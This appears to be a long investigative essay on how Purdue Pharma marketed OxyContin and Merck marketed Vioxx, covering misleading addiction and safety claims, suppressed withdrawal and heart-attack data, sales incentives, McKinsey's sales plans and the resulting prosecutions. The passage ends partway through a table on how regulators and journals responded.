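Purdue admitted in 2007 that some of its supervisors and employees had promoted OxyContin falsely "with the intent to defraud or mislead". The sales force turned the label's cautious sentence into much stronger claims. Managers told sales representatives they could say that OxyContin potentially created less chance of addiction than ordinary opioids. Some representatives went further and told doctors that the drug caused no "buzz" and had less potential for abuse, and that they could use it to "weed out" addicts and drug seekers.

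Representatives also learned to say that drug users would struggle to extract oxycodone from the tablets for injection. Purdue's own study had shown that someone could recover about 68 percent of the oxycodone in a 10 mg tablet.

Purdue used graphs to make its argument about euphoria look scientific. In October 1995 it sent the FDA its proposed launch materials, which claimed "fewer peaks and valleys" in blood levels than with ordinary oxycodone. The graph showed only OxyContin's curve, on a logarithmic scale, which makes high peaks look flatter. FDA staff suggested showing both drugs so that readers could judge the claim. Purdue replied in January 1996 that it had deleted the claim.

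But the claim returned in December 1998, when Purdue sponsored training for all its district sales managers. A pharmacist it had hired showed them a graph that did not use the company's clinical data. On the graph, short-acting opioids swung between euphoria and pain while OxyContin stayed level. From about 1999, trainers at headquarters let some new representatives draw their own versions, and representatives used similar drawings with doctors until mid-2001. Purdue had a graph of real results from one of its own trials, so it did not need an invented one to explain how the tablet worked.

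Purdue also benefited because many doctors already believed, wrongly, that oxycodone was weaker than morphine. It is about twice as potent. In May 1997 Michael Friedman, the head of sales and marketing, told Richard Sackler that he did not plan to correct this belief. Sackler, a senior executive and a member of the family that owned Purdue, replied, "I agree with you", according to ProPublica, which obtained his sealed 2015 deposition. Sackler testified that when his colleagues described morphine as "stronger", they meant more frightening, because patients associated it with dying. Purdue pointed out that the label stated the true potency. But another executive had told Sackler in 1997 that doctors were using OxyContin much earlier for non-cancer pain because they thought oxycodone was weaker.

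### The withdrawal data

Purdue had some evidence on dependence from a trial of low-dose OxyContin in people with osteoarthritis. Patients took scheduled breaks from the drug, which let researchers check for withdrawal symptoms. In January 1997 Purdue reported to the FDA that no investigator had recorded "withdrawal syndrome" as a side effect during the breaks. The same report showed that 28 patients, or 26 percent, had symptoms during at least one break. The most common included nervousness, insomnia, nausea, anxiety and diarrhoea, all of which opioid withdrawal can cause.

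Both statements could be true, because the number of withdrawal cases depended on what doctors wrote on a form. If a doctor wrote "insomnia" and "nervousness", the patient did not count as a case. In February 1999 a British affiliate of Purdue looked at the symptoms instead and identified eight patients in the trial who might have had withdrawal. It warned that the number could be too high, because some might have been in pain again, but advised that it was "safer to over report, than under report this potential problem".

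In March 2000, a medical journal published the trial in an article that Purdue employees had helped draft. The article described two patients who had withdrawal symptoms after stopping 60 or 70 mg a day, but concluded that patients on less than 60 mg could stop without tapering. That May, Purdue's medical department passed on a report from a patient who could not stop taking 20 mg a day without withdrawal symptoms, and noted at least three such calls in two days. In June, the company sent the article to its entire sales force with a tip on using it to make sales.

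In February 2001 a further review found that eleven patients in the trial had side effects that might have been due to withdrawal, about one in ten of the 106 participants reported in the agreed statement. An employee asked a supervisor whether to write up the data or if this would "add to the current negative press". The supervisor advised against writing it up. Between that review and the end of June, Purdue distributed another 10,615 copies of the original article to sales representatives.

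In August 2026 *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as the journal is now called, refused to retract the article because the editors saw no fabrication or falsification, according to Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won't retract oxycodone paper despite author request, citing no 'falsification'* (2026). One of its authors, Roy Fleischmann, had signed the request for retraction but then changed his mind, saying that the manuscript was accurate and discussed dependence. His defence of the printed figures does not address the critics' complaint that Purdue left out data.

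### Warnings that reached executives

In January 1997 Purdue's sales team told Sackler that Merck-Medco was cautioning doctors that patients with chronic pain might abuse OxyContin. Merck-Medco, then owned by Merck, managed drug benefits for insurers and employers. Sackler proposed a "convincing presentation" to rebut its guidance, according to Axios' *New court documents show former Purdue Pharma chief's role in marketing OxyContin* (2019). Public Citizen, a consumer group, quotes him suggesting that staff plan "a presentation about addiction". Purdue had no study showing that OxyContin carried a lower risk of addiction.

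A month later Robert Kaiko, who had developed OxyContin for Purdue, gave Sackler a more direct warning. Executives were discussing whether they could persuade German officials to let the company sell the drug without the controls that apply to narcotics. Kaiko wrote that products containing oxycodone were "still among the most abused opioids in the U.S." and that an uncontrolled OxyContin would very probably lead to abuse in Germany too. Sackler replied, "How substantially would it improve your sales?" German officials kept the controls. In his deposition Sackler said he had never really favoured the plan and had only been encouraging a colleague.

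Kaiko sent this warning more than a year after the American launch, and he was not objecting to OxyContin's sale in the United States, where it was already a controlled drug. But the warning shows that the tablet's developer did not expect slow release to prevent abuse, while Purdue's representatives were telling American doctors that it would.

It is less clear when Purdue first heard of widespread abuse in the United States. The company told Marketplace that it learned of the problem in February 2000 from Jay McCloskey, the federal prosecutor in Maine. The agreed statement records only that, by March 2000, supervisors and employees in different parts of the company had received reports of abuse from different communities. The Los Angeles Times' *Firm admits deceit about painkiller* reports that, according to prosecutors, Purdue had kept making its claims despite warnings from doctors, the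 media and its own sales force.

Even if Purdue knew nothing before February 2000, it had sixteen months to correct what its representatives were saying. Instead, in November 2000, it added the words "when used properly for the management of pain" to the label's statement that delayed absorption was believed to reduce abuse liability. Managers told representatives to promote OxyContin with the new wording, and some representatives continued to tell doctors that it meant the drug caused less euphoria and less addiction.

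In January 2001 a sales representative described to Sackler a meeting at a local high school, organised by mothers whose children had died of OxyContin overdoses. On 8 February executives discussed a federal prosecutor's report of 59 deaths in a single state. "This is not too bad," Sackler wrote. "It could have been far worse." By March the *New York Times* was linking the drug to at least 120 deaths. These emails come from the Massachusetts lawsuit, and Purdue complained that the state had "cherry-picked" from tens of millions of documents, according to WJCT's *Massachusetts Attorney General Implicates Family Behind Purdue Pharma In Opioid Deaths*. The complaint is a fair caution about tone, since a single email can misrepresent what an executive thought, but the emails still show that Sackler had been told of the deaths by February 2001.

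### Blaming the abusers

Sackler was by then running Purdue, and he already blamed the people who abused OxyContin. "We have to hammer on the abusers in every way possible," he wrote on 1 February 2001. "They are the culprits and the problem." In another email that year he called them "victimizers" (Katersky, 2019, *Former Purdue Pharma CEO called opioid addicts 'victimizers' in 2001 email*).

This explanation was partly true, since people were crushing the tablets and many of them had bought or stolen the drug. But how many people abuse a drug depends partly on its maker, which decides how much each tablet contains, how easily it crushes and how many doctors to persuade to prescribe it. Federal law reflected this by requiring courts, when they judged whether a drug's labelling was misleading, to consider the consequences of "customary or usual" use as well as of the use the label prescribed.

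Blaming abusers also made the claim of low addiction risk almost impossible to disprove. Suppose 1,000 people start taking OxyContin for back pain and 50 become addicted. If the company reclassifies those 50 as abusers, it can still report that nobody who used the drug properly became addicted. The condition Purdue added to the label in November 2000 had this effect, because abuse was by definition not proper use. A Canadian advertisement from September 2000 contained a similar condition, stating that abuse was "not a problem" in pain patients for whom the opioid was appropriate, according to Dalhousie University's *Facts supporting call for a criminal investigation of Purdue Pharma in Canada*, a document by campaigners.

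A trial against placebo could test Merck's naproxen explanation for the VIGOR heart attacks by showing whether Vioxx was harmful. Purdue could have tested its own explanation by following patients from their first prescription and counting everyone who became addicted, however they later took the drug.

A letter Purdue received on 14 February 2001 shows why the division between patients and abusers was too simple. A mother wrote that her 28-year-old son, who had a bad back, had died on New Year's Day after his doctor switched him from Vicodin, a weaker opioid, to OxyContin. She did not say how he had taken the tablets, but he had begun as a patient. An employee who read the letter noted "a liability issue".

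According to the Massachusetts lawsuit, Purdue was also distributing publications in 2007 that described signs of addiction in patients under a doctor's care as "pseudoaddiction", meaning that the patients were seeking relief from untreated pain and needed more opioids. Some patients in pain do ask for more medicine for that reason. But doctors who followed the idea as a general rule would respond to a possible symptom of addiction by raising the dose.

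Purdue's May 2001 plan to combat abuse included tamper-resistant prescription pads, radio announcements for teenagers, courses for doctors and placebo tablets for police to use in undercover operations. Vice reported that Sackler's lawyer, David Bernick, cited his client's support for the plan as evidence that Sackler took the problem seriously. The measures Purdue listed for Marketplace targeted doctors, dealers and drug users, and none changed the tablet or limited its strength.

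In July 2001 the FDA and Purdue removed the sentence about delayed absorption from the label. But in January 2003 the agency found that the main text of two Purdue journal advertisements still omitted the drug's fatal risks and potential for abuse, according to its warning letter, reproduced by Public Citizen.

### The prescribers Purdue suspected

When a Purdue company pleaded guilty in May 2007, Purdue said the illegal acts had ended before July 2001 and that it had since changed its marketing, according to KFF Health News' *Purdue Pharma, Executives Plead Guilty to Misbranding OxyContin, Fined $634.5M*. It accepted responsibility for the "past misstatements". In 2020, Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that had begun in May 2007.

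The later case concerned the diversion of prescribed opioids. Since 2002 Purdue had required its representatives to report signs of diversion, such as long queues outside a clinic or patients paying in cash. Senior employees reviewed each report and could place a doctor on a list called "Region Zero", which representatives had to stop visiting. Between 2007 and 2018 the company received reports or reviewed data on about 6,500 prescribers and pharmacies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), which set out the charges. Purdue's failures came in deciding how to respond to the safety signals its system detected.

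Purdue had a strong financial reason to ignore the reports. It knew that 2 percent of opioid prescribers wrote nearly four-fifths of OxyContin prescriptions, and its own analysis showed that the highest prescribers were the most likely to be involved in diversion. In over a hundred cases, it kept marketing to prescribers despite information that they were diverting drugs. In hundreds of others, it stopped sales visits but still honoured discount cards linked to the prescriber. In thousands, it stopped marketing but did not alert the authorities, and it continued to earn money from the prescriptions. Doctors on the Region Zero list brought in more than $100 million a year.

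The charges describe one prescriber in Nevada. In October 2009 a representative reported a pharmacist's complaint that this prescriber's patients were selling their OxyContin. A second report, in June 2010, mentioned that the prescriber was nicknamed "Candyman" for putting every patient on the highest possible dose. A third, in July, described a patient taking 80 mg five times a day. Purdue stopped visiting the prescriber in August 2010, but within a week a senior employee confirmed that the company sometimes mailed discount coupons to doctors on the list.

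In October 2011 Purdue resumed the visits, although it knew the prescriber had let an unsupervised nurse write opioid prescriptions. A draft memo cited the drop in the prescriber's opioid prescriptions as a reason to return. The drop might have been a sign of improvement, but it also reduced Purdue's sales. From the first report until it disbanded its opioid sales force in 2018, Purdue visited this prescriber about 371 times and took in more than $4.9 million from the resulting OxyContin prescriptions. It never contacted the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) about the case.

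*Mass AGO Pre Hearing Memo and Exhibits* (2019), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, makes similar allegations about Fathalla Mashali, who ran pain clinics in Massachusetts and Rhode Island. A representative reported in January 2012 that the DEA was investigating him, and a few days later that he was charging patients $300 in cash. Purdue told its staff to avoid only his Rhode Island office, and they kept visiting both. Eighteen months passed before Purdue ordered them to stop. By then the two representatives who covered him were emailing each other about patients who brought folding chairs for the wait. A sales manager worried about losing the district's largest OxyContin prescriber.

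In meetings and calls during 2011, Purdue nevertheless assured the DEA that the programme kept the company from marketing to doctors involved in diversion. It also gave the DEA sales figures that included the suspect prescriptions without identifying them. The DEA uses such figures to set an annual limit on how much oxycodone companies may make, so illegal demand counted as medical need. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Purdue admitted in its plea that it had told the DEA its controls worked while marketing to more than 100 providers it had good reason to suspect. Good Morning America reported that Purdue's chairman, Steve Miller, conceded in court that the company had failed to account for 1.4 million OxyContin prescriptions by questionable providers.

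### The crush-resistant tablet

In 2010, fourteen years after the launch, Purdue replaced the original OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush. The change unintentionally tested who had been using the drug, because it gave people who snorted or injected it a strong reason to stop but had little effect on patients who swallowed their tablets whole. Purdue's internal analysis showed that prescriptions by Region Zero doctors soon fell by two-thirds.

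Prosecutors regard this as direct evidence that these doctors were supplying abusers. Other causes, such as police pressure on the doctors, could account for some of the fall, but such a large drop so soon after the change is hard to explain without abuse. Purdue still did not take significant steps to report the doctors who remained on its list.

The new tablet did not treat addiction. Two earlier studies, which Alpert and colleagues summarise, compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010. Heroin deaths grew much faster in states where misuse had been more common, as people who could no longer crush the tablets switched to heroin. Later work found that deaths from synthetic opioids also grew faster in those states, once dealers began to mix fentanyl, a far more potent opioid, into heroin. These studies suggest that the tablet's design mattered a great deal, but that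 Purdue changed it too late to help many people who were already addicted.

### How many deaths OxyContin caused

Overdose deaths rose in the same years as OxyContin sales, but so did the prescribing of other opioids, and many local economies declined. To separate these influences, Alpert and colleagues used a difference in state prescription rules. When OxyContin went on sale in 1996, doctors in California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had to write prescriptions for Schedule II drugs on triplicate forms, with one copy for the doctor, one for the pharmacy and one for the state monitoring agency. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Purdue's market research found that few doctors in these states would prescribe OxyContin and recommended promoting it only in other states.

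The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups changed:

effect = (change in deaths in the other states) − (change in deaths in the triplicate states)

Subtracting the second change removes national trends if the two groups' overdose rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. Those rates followed similar trends from 1983 to 1995 and were higher in the triplicate states. Within a few years of the launch, the other states had the higher rates. By 2000 they were receiving more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states.

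| Period | Extra overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people in states without triplicate forms | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31 percent |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68 percent |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76 percent |

Alpert and colleagues estimate that if the other states had also required triplicate prescription forms in 1996, they would have had 34 percent fewer overdose deaths and 45 percent fewer opioid overdose deaths through 2017.

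The most convincing check is a comparison with hydrocodone, a similar opioid that did not require triplicate forms during most of the period. Its distribution per person was almost identical in the two groups of states, so doctors in triplicate states were not simply more reluctant to treat pain with opioids. The result also held when the researchers compared only large states or only urban counties, and when they controlled for later drug policies. If economic despair had been responsible, suicides and alcohol-related liver deaths might have followed the same pattern, but they did not.

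It is harder to tell whether the marketing or the forms made the difference. Indiana and Michigan had ended their triplicate programmes in 1994, and their overdose deaths then grew like those in states that had never had one. The researchers conclude that the forms left no lasting habit of caution and that Purdue's marketing explains why the gap persisted after the last programme ended in 2004. But this test depends on only two states, and the researchers had no state figures for marketing in the launch years. From 2013 to 2016, Purdue's promotional payments to doctors for OxyContin were 44 to 71 percent higher per person in the states without triplicate forms. This fits their account, but the payments were made long after the launch.

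The study measures the combined effect of OxyContin's arrival and promotion, so it can't show how many people would have died if Purdue had sold the same tablet but described its risk honestly.

### Purdue's defence

Purdue's strongest argument is that the FDA approved the label and probably wrote its most damaging sentence. Doctors had good reason to trust an official label, and the agency shares responsibility for a statement nobody had tested on the drug. But the FDA approved a statement of belief about delayed absorption, not the claims that OxyContin caused no buzz, would expose addicts or was safe to stop abruptly. Its reviewers had also advised against claims of superiority.

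Purdue has also argued that it was a minor player in the opioid market, which ProPublica disputed in 2019 using government data, according to Truthdig. Its market share depends on whether opioids are measured by number of tablets or by weight of the drug. One 80 mg OxyContin tablet contains as much oxycodone as sixteen 5 mg tablets. If OxyContin made up 4 of every 100 opioid tablets sold, averaging 40 mg each, and the other 96 contained 5 mg of oxycodone each, it would account for a quarter of the drug by weight. Market share also leaves out any effect on competitors' sales. Alpert and colleagues found that prescriptions for other oxycodone products also rose in the states without triplicate forms, perhaps because Purdue had persuaded doctors that opioids in general were safe for chronic pain.

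A lawyer for Purdue blamed the epidemic on doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and people who supplied drugs illegally, and said the company had "no control" over them. Although Purdue could not take away a doctor's licence, it could stop visiting the doctor, cancel the discount cards and call the DEA. The 2020 case concerned its failure to do those things.

The argument about fentanyl is stronger, but fentanyl can't explain the extra deaths before 2010. Between 1999 and 2010, the only meaningful difference in opioid deaths between the two groups of states was in the category that includes oxycodone. Illicit fentanyl did drive much of the later rise in deaths, and Purdue neither made nor sold it. Fentanyl also spread unevenly across the country for reasons unrelated to OxyContin, so the estimate for 2011 to 2017 is the least secure of the three, although the results hold when the researchers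 allow for different trends in each region.

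## How sales targets shaped what doctors were told

Doctors heard many of the claims about Vioxx and OxyContin from sales representatives, who earned more when those doctors prescribed more. Both companies turned their revenue goals into sales targets for each territory, then used those targets to decide which doctors the representatives should visit and what to tell them.

### Merck's sales force

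In November 2004 a US House committee asked Merck for the material it had used to train and instruct its Vioxx sales staff. Merck handed over more than 20,000 pages. Henry Waxman, the committee's senior Democrat, summarised them for his party's members in *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (2005).

One party's staff chose which pages to quote, but others can check their work against documents from the committee's minority office, which are now in the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Vioxx Marketing Collection*. Waxman acknowledged that he could not say whether Merck was better or worse than its rivals. The committee had no sales documents from any other company, including Pfizer, which sold Celebrex.

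Merck assigned more than 3,000 representatives to talk to doctors about Vioxx. It bought pharmacy data showing how often each doctor prescribed Merck's drugs and competing ones, and it graded doctors from D to A+ on the results. It also estimated each doctor's "Merck potential", the dollar value of the prescriptions a representative could realistically win. Representatives' cash bonuses depended on sales in their territory, and they could see their estimated bonus next to the monthly figures.

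A course called Selling Skills divided a sales visit into steps. The representative described a suitable patient, asked questions to steer the discussion, delivered the message about the drug, dealt with any "obstacle" and closed by asking the doctor to do something specific. An obstacle was any concern a doctor had about prescribing the drug, so a question about heart attacks counted as one.

Another course sorted journal articles into "approved" and "background" ones. The approved articles gave doctors reasons to prescribe Merck's drugs. Discussing background articles with a doctor was "a clear violation of Company Policy", and representatives had to refer questions about these articles to Merck's medical services department.

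Merck also had a training document called "Dodge Ball Vioxx", in which the listed answer to some safety questions was "DODGE!". According to California Healthline's *Merck Officials Explain Internal Documents Related To Safety Risks of Vioxx*, Merck's general counsel, Kenneth Frazier, said this was a team game that taught staff to answer in FDA-approved language. He said a "dodge" card let a team pass on a question. His explanation is plausible, but the bulletins Merck sent to its sales force are much better evidence of what it wanted doctors to hear.

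### The Cardiovascular Card

On 27 March 2000 Merck announced the results of VIGOR, in which patients on Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen. Nine days later it sent its sales force an incentive plan that paid $2,000 for meeting each of three market-share targets. Merck had probably drawn up the plan before it knew the results, because the first target had a March deadline, but it still sent the plan after announcing them.

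Doctors soon began asking whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. On 28 April Merck issued the "Cardiovascular Card", a folded pamphlet for sales representatives to show doctors, which left out the VIGOR trial. According to one panel, patients on older anti-inflammatory drugs died at 11 times the rate of patients on Vioxx, and died from heart attacks and strokes at 8 times the rate.

The second claim rested on cardiovascular death rates of 0.1 on Vioxx, 0.8 on the older drugs and 0 on placebo. The card didn't give the number of deaths or a statistical test. One of its two sources was a research abstract covering 3,595 patients who took Vioxx for an average of 5.5 months. In that group, a rate of 0.1 per hundred means between one and five deaths, depending on rounding and on whether the rate is per 100 patients or per 100 patient-years. One or two more deaths could have changed the ratio between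 the Vioxx and older-drug rates severalfold. The card also described the 3,595 patients as 3,595 "person-years", but at 5.5 months each they contributed about 1,650.

The numbers meant little. The placebo figure was zero, so anyone who took the eightfold advantage over older drugs at face value would also have to conclude that Vioxx was infinitely more dangerous than placebo. When Merck's medical services department sent the same table to a doctor in March 2001, it left out the placebo column.

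Another panel of the card showed almost the same rate of heart attacks on Vioxx as on the older drugs. If that was right, an eightfold difference in deaths from heart attacks and strokes was very probably due to chance. Merck also interpreted the figures inconsistently. In May 2001 it told representatives to quote cardiovascular death rates of 0.1 against 0.8, but in August an executive, Jo Jerman, told them the card showed "similar" rates.

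The trials behind the card were also unsuited to assessing cardiovascular risk. Merck had run them before approval to test pain relief in osteoarthritis, and no outside specialists had reviewed the suspected heart attacks and strokes. Fewer than 300 patients had taken 50 mg a day for more than six months, compared with about 4,000 assigned to that dose in VIGOR. Merck pooled studies with different doses, lengths and comparators, although in April 1999 FDA staff had publicly explained the problems with combining them. In 2005 an FDA medical reviewer told the committee's staff that the relevance of these trials to the drug's cardiovascular safety was "nonexistent".

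Merck had a reason to show doctors results from lower doses, since VIGOR had tested an unusually high dose. It could have presented those results alongside VIGOR's, with the number of deaths and a confidence interval.

### Instructions not to raise the study

On 8 February 2001 the FDA's advisers concluded that doctors should know about the excess of cardiovascular events in VIGOR. The next day Merck sent its sales force a bulletin that read "DO NOT INITIATE DISCUSSIONS" on the meeting or the study. If doctors asked, representatives were to say that VIGOR was not in the label and "I cannot discuss the study with you." They could then offer to pass on a written question and show the doctor the Cardiovascular Card, apparently without leaving a copy.

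Waxman points out that the law allowed representatives to discuss safety evidence that was not in the label. Merck also applied its rule to only one side of the evidence. The card's figures were not in the label either, and the FDA refused when Merck asked to add them in 2002. Doctors who wrote in did learn about VIGOR, but Merck's reply gave them the card's data first.

Sales targets rose while these instructions were in force. Early in 2001 Merck launched "Project A&A XXceleration" (for arthritis and analgesia) and asked office-based representatives to list their top 50 high-volume doctors. In a voicemail on 27 April, Jerman said that Vioxx had a record 51.2 percent of the market for COX-2 drugs and that staff who gained another two to four points would be "rewarded handsomely".

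On 22 May the *New York Times* questioned the drug's cardiovascular safety. Merck responded with a press release titled, by Waxman's account, "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety of Vioxx". The FDA later called that claim "simply incomprehensible" in a warning letter. In a bulletin the next day, Merck again told representatives not to bring up VIGOR or the press coverage. If a doctor asked, they were to read out the card's death rates, so a doctor worried by the article could hear that the older drugs were deadlier.

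Merck kept to this approach after Mukherjee and colleagues urged caution in August. That autumn it launched "Project Offense", which included a script called the "CV Obstacle Response". In the script, the representative went through the whole card, said "I hope this data has addressed your concern" and moved on to new data on pain relief.

In April 2002 the FDA and Merck added the VIGOR trial and two placebo-controlled studies to the Vioxx label, which described the significance of their cardiovascular findings as "unknown". In September 2003, when Merck-funded researchers were about to report more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking Celebrex, Merck again told its representatives not to raise the subject. If a doctor asked, they were now to say that the label called the significance of the findings "unknown", although the label had used that word about the three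 earlier studies.

Waxman's evidence consists of instructions to sales representatives, so it can't show how many representatives followed them or how many doctors believed what they heard. He thought the sales effort only partly explained why Vioxx kept selling, and also mentioned advertising to patients and the FDA's failure to warn the public promptly.

### Purdue's bonuses and call lists

Purdue paid bonuses to representatives who met the sales quotas for their territories. GAO reported that the quota for earning the same bonus rose as OxyContin sales grew. A representative whose doctors prescribed only as much as before would therefore fall behind. In 2001 the average representative earned $55,000 in salary and $71,500 in bonuses, and the highest bonus was nearly $240,000. Purdue estimated that OxyContin bonuses rose from about $1 million in 1996 to $40 million in 2001.

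GAO does not mention a separate bonus for higher doses, but stronger tablets brought in more money, so Purdue had little need for one. Carol Panara, a representative who resigned in 2013, showed reporters how the bonus system rewarded sales of higher doses, according to LegalReader. In a statement for Montana's lawsuit against Purdue, another representative described a bonus based on the number of opioid prescriptions his doctors wrote, which paid more for OxyContin prescriptions (Mother Jones, *I Was Directed to Market OxyContin*, 2018). These accounts come from critics and opponents of the company, but they fit the pay figures that Purdue itself gave GAO.

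Each Purdue sales representative kept a list of 105 to 140 doctors and made about 35 visits a week. The company directed representatives to the heaviest opioid prescribers and to family doctors who might start prescribing OxyContin. By 2000 the lists covered at least 70,000 doctors. *Evaluation of the strategies opioid manufacturers used to recruit health professionals* cites earlier research that linked promotional visits to a 13.3 percent rise in prescriptions for brand-name opioids. Some of that link may exist because companies chose to visit doctors who were going to prescribe more anyway.

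Purdue gave its sales force regular reports on what each doctor prescribed. It could have used the same reports to find doctors who were supplying abusers, but it did not tell representatives to look for signs of this until autumn 2002. In 2001 the federal prosecutor for western Virginia warned the company that a representative might earn a bonus from one doctor's prescriptions. The representative best placed to notice a suspicious rise in those prescriptions could also gain the most from it. After the warning, Purdue capped the bonus a representative could earn from growth in a single doctor's prescriptions.

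Purdue also gave sales representatives coupons for a free first supply of OxyContin, which doctors could pass on to patients. In 1998 and 1999 each representative had 25 coupons for a 30-day supply, and in 2000 each had 90 coupons for a seven-day supply. Patients had redeemed about 34,000 coupons when Purdue ended the programme in 2001. The makers of two similar opioids used coupons too, but a patient given a month's free supply of a strong opioid can become dependent before paying for a prescription.

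When GAO published its findings in 2003, a Purdue spokesperson replied that there was no "clear indication that our marketing has led to diversion and abuse" (quoted in KFF Health News' *Purdue Pharma Made Improper Claims Regarding Painkiller OxyContin, GAO Report Says*). GAO could not determine from its data whether it had, and researchers did not compare states with and without triplicate prescription forms until much later.

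### McKinsey's plan to "turbocharge" sales

The consulting firm McKinsey worked for Purdue on 75 projects in the United States between 2004 and 2019 and earned about $93.5 million. McKinsey accepted as true a statement of facts about this work, which prosecutors filed in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia in 2024.

OxyContin sales began to fall as soon as Purdue introduced its crush-resistant tablet in August 2010. Purdue attributed much of the decline to lost prescriptions for people who had been abusing the drug and to new safeguards against unnecessary prescribing. It had asked McKinsey to map where abuse was happening. Using commercial data on individual doctors, the consultants noticed that a few doctors wrote a large share of the prescriptions, some of them "for unclear reasons". Purdue shelved the project in March 2012. The next month, a member of the family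 that owned Purdue asked what "corrective actions" the company was taking to address the fall in sales.

In May 2013 Purdue hired McKinsey to find ways to increase OxyContin revenue. McKinsey's plan to "turbocharge" sales focused on "High Value Prescribers", the doctors likely to write the most additional prescriptions if sales representatives visited them. Some already wrote 25 times as many OxyContin prescriptions as similar doctors. McKinsey identified them with the same commercial data it had used to study abuse, and it now treated a high volume of prescriptions, previously a possible warning sign, as a reason to visit. McKinsey also advised Purdue to give representatives less freedom to choose whom they visited. It estimated the potential gain at more than $200 million in one year.

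On 12 August 2013 a McKinsey consultant sent the team a *Los Angeles Times* article about Purdue's database of hundreds of doctors it suspected of reckless prescribing. Eight days later McKinsey presented its plan for "Turbocharging the Sales Engine". Board members from the family that owned Purdue then gave the proposals what one partner called a "ringing endorsement".

Purdue kept a list, called Region Zero, of doctors its sales representatives had to avoid, and it was supposed to remove those doctors from its new target lists. In January 2014 a McKinsey consultant passed on feedback that "the target list still contains region 0 prescribers". Purdue later explained that only a decision by its lawyers, not a report to the legal department, removed a doctor from the target list, so representatives could still have a doctor they had reported as a sales target. In the first quarter of 2014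 more than 62 percent of representatives earned bonuses of at least $11,000, which Purdue partly credited to McKinsey's plan.

In June 2016, McKinsey was still recommending visits to practices with heavy prescribers. The 10 prescribers at one clinic in its presentation had written almost 12,000 OxyContin prescriptions, more than twice as many as the 1,261 prescribers at a teaching hospital. Two months earlier, federal prosecutors had charged the clinic's owner with running a criminal conspiracy, and he later pleaded guilty.

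### The overdose rebates and the 2024 settlement

By late 2017, some health insurers had stopped covering OxyContin and others were threatening to. McKinsey suggested that Purdue pay insurers a rebate whenever one of their members overdosed on the drug or developed an opioid use disorder. On one slide, it proposed $7,000 per case. McKinsey was considering rebates of roughly $6,000 to $14,000 and estimated that they could cost Purdue between $52.8 million and $123 million for its seven largest insurance accounts, which implies about 8,800 cases.

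Purdue did not adopt the proposal. The rebates would have gone to insurers, not to patients or distributors, and their main purpose was to keep insurers paying for OxyContin. McKinsey told Purdue that they would also "align incentives with payors to address the opioid crisis". In principle, a company that pays for each overdose does have a reason to prevent overdoses, but even the highest estimate of the rebates was only about 5 percent of the drug's $2.5 billion sales in 2013.

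On 13 December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors charged its American subsidiary with conspiring with Purdue to misbrand drugs, a misdemeanour, and with destroying records, a felony. They deferred the prosecution for five years, during which McKinsey may not work on the marketing or sale of controlled substances. A former senior partner, Martin Elling, agreed to plead guilty to obstruction of justice for deleting files about Purdue. McKinsey had already agreed to pay $989.9 million to settle other claims over its sales and marketing work for Purdue, according to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024).

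McKinsey admitted that focusing on High Value Prescribers had led to unsafe, ineffective and medically unnecessary prescriptions, and that people often diverted the drugs. McKinsey (2024) also wrote, "we should not have undertaken sales and marketing work for Purdue Pharma". According to the agreed statement, the firm did not know that Region Zero doctors were on the target lists. That claim is hard to reconcile with its consultant's email of January 2014.

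### Who could report a danger or stop a message

Merck learned about the heart attacks from its trials. Representatives visiting doctors had no way to detect them, so they depended on headquarters for the information. A few managers therefore controlled what 3,000 representatives said and could change it overnight, as they did after the FDA's advisers met. The silence about VIGOR was company policy. Waxman records no case in which Merck's scientists or lawyers stopped one of these bulletins, and representatives used the Cardiovascular Card for about two years.

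At Purdue, much of the evidence came from the sales force. Representatives in Tennessee noted patients paying cash and a knife fight outside a doctor's office, according to WPLN's *Tennessee Attorneys Reveal Call Logs of OxyContin Sales Reps*. The state's lawyers say Purdue contacted that doctor 31 more times after he lost his licence.

Purdue's lawyers could remove a doctor from the list of those sales reps visited. They had so much influence over marketing that staff described the company to McKinsey as a "law firm that occasionally sells drugs". In July 2013 the in-house lawyer who knew most about preventing abuse pointed out mistakes in McKinsey's data analysis, and a McKinsey partner complained to Purdue's leaders that this was "outside the process". That autumn Purdue asked McKinsey for examples of how Purdue's "conservatism" had held back promotion.

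In their accounts of the two companies' records, investigators describe no bonus for reporting a danger. At Purdue, reporting a doctor could make a sales quota harder to meet. For example, a representative might need 1,000 prescriptions to meet a quota and get 200 of them from a doctor who seemed suspicious. If Purdue stopped visits to that doctor without lowering the quota, the representative would have to find 200 prescriptions elsewhere. Some representatives still reported doctors, and their reports led to most of Purdue's referrals of 39 health professionals to the authorities by September 2003. Another representative told BusinessDay that managers had blocked a report about a suspected pill mill because its parent practice was in a colleague's territory.

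One pharmacy chain removed this kind of incentive. Under an agreement with the DEA, announced in June 2013, it stopped counting controlled drugs towards its pharmacists' bonuses. It also had them check for warning signs such as large orders and cash payments. McKinsey calculated that the chain's reduced purchases accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the fall in OxyContin units between March and June. Much of that fall came before the announcement, so the checks probably mattered more than the change in pay. McKinsey treated the chain's policy as a barrier to sales, and advised Purdue to raise it with the chain's senior managers and to explore selling OxyContin by mail.

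## How regulators, journals and critics responded

Merck and Purdue decided what their sales staff told doctors, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), medical journals and university researchers were free to tell doctors something different. They acted slowly, even when they had much of the evidence. Most had little power to act on it, and all needed something from the companies.

| Outside check | What it knew | What it could compel | What it needed from the company |
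|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, on Vioxx | All 20 heart attacks in VIGOR, by October 2000 | Withdrawal of the drug after a hearing, but no label change before 2007 | Trial data, and consent to a new label |
| FDA's outside advisers | Merck's and the FDA's analyses, from February 2001 | Nothing | Most of the data they discussed |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | The VIGOR manuscript, and from 2001 the three missing heart attacks | Changes before publication | Accurate figures; it also earned money from reprints |
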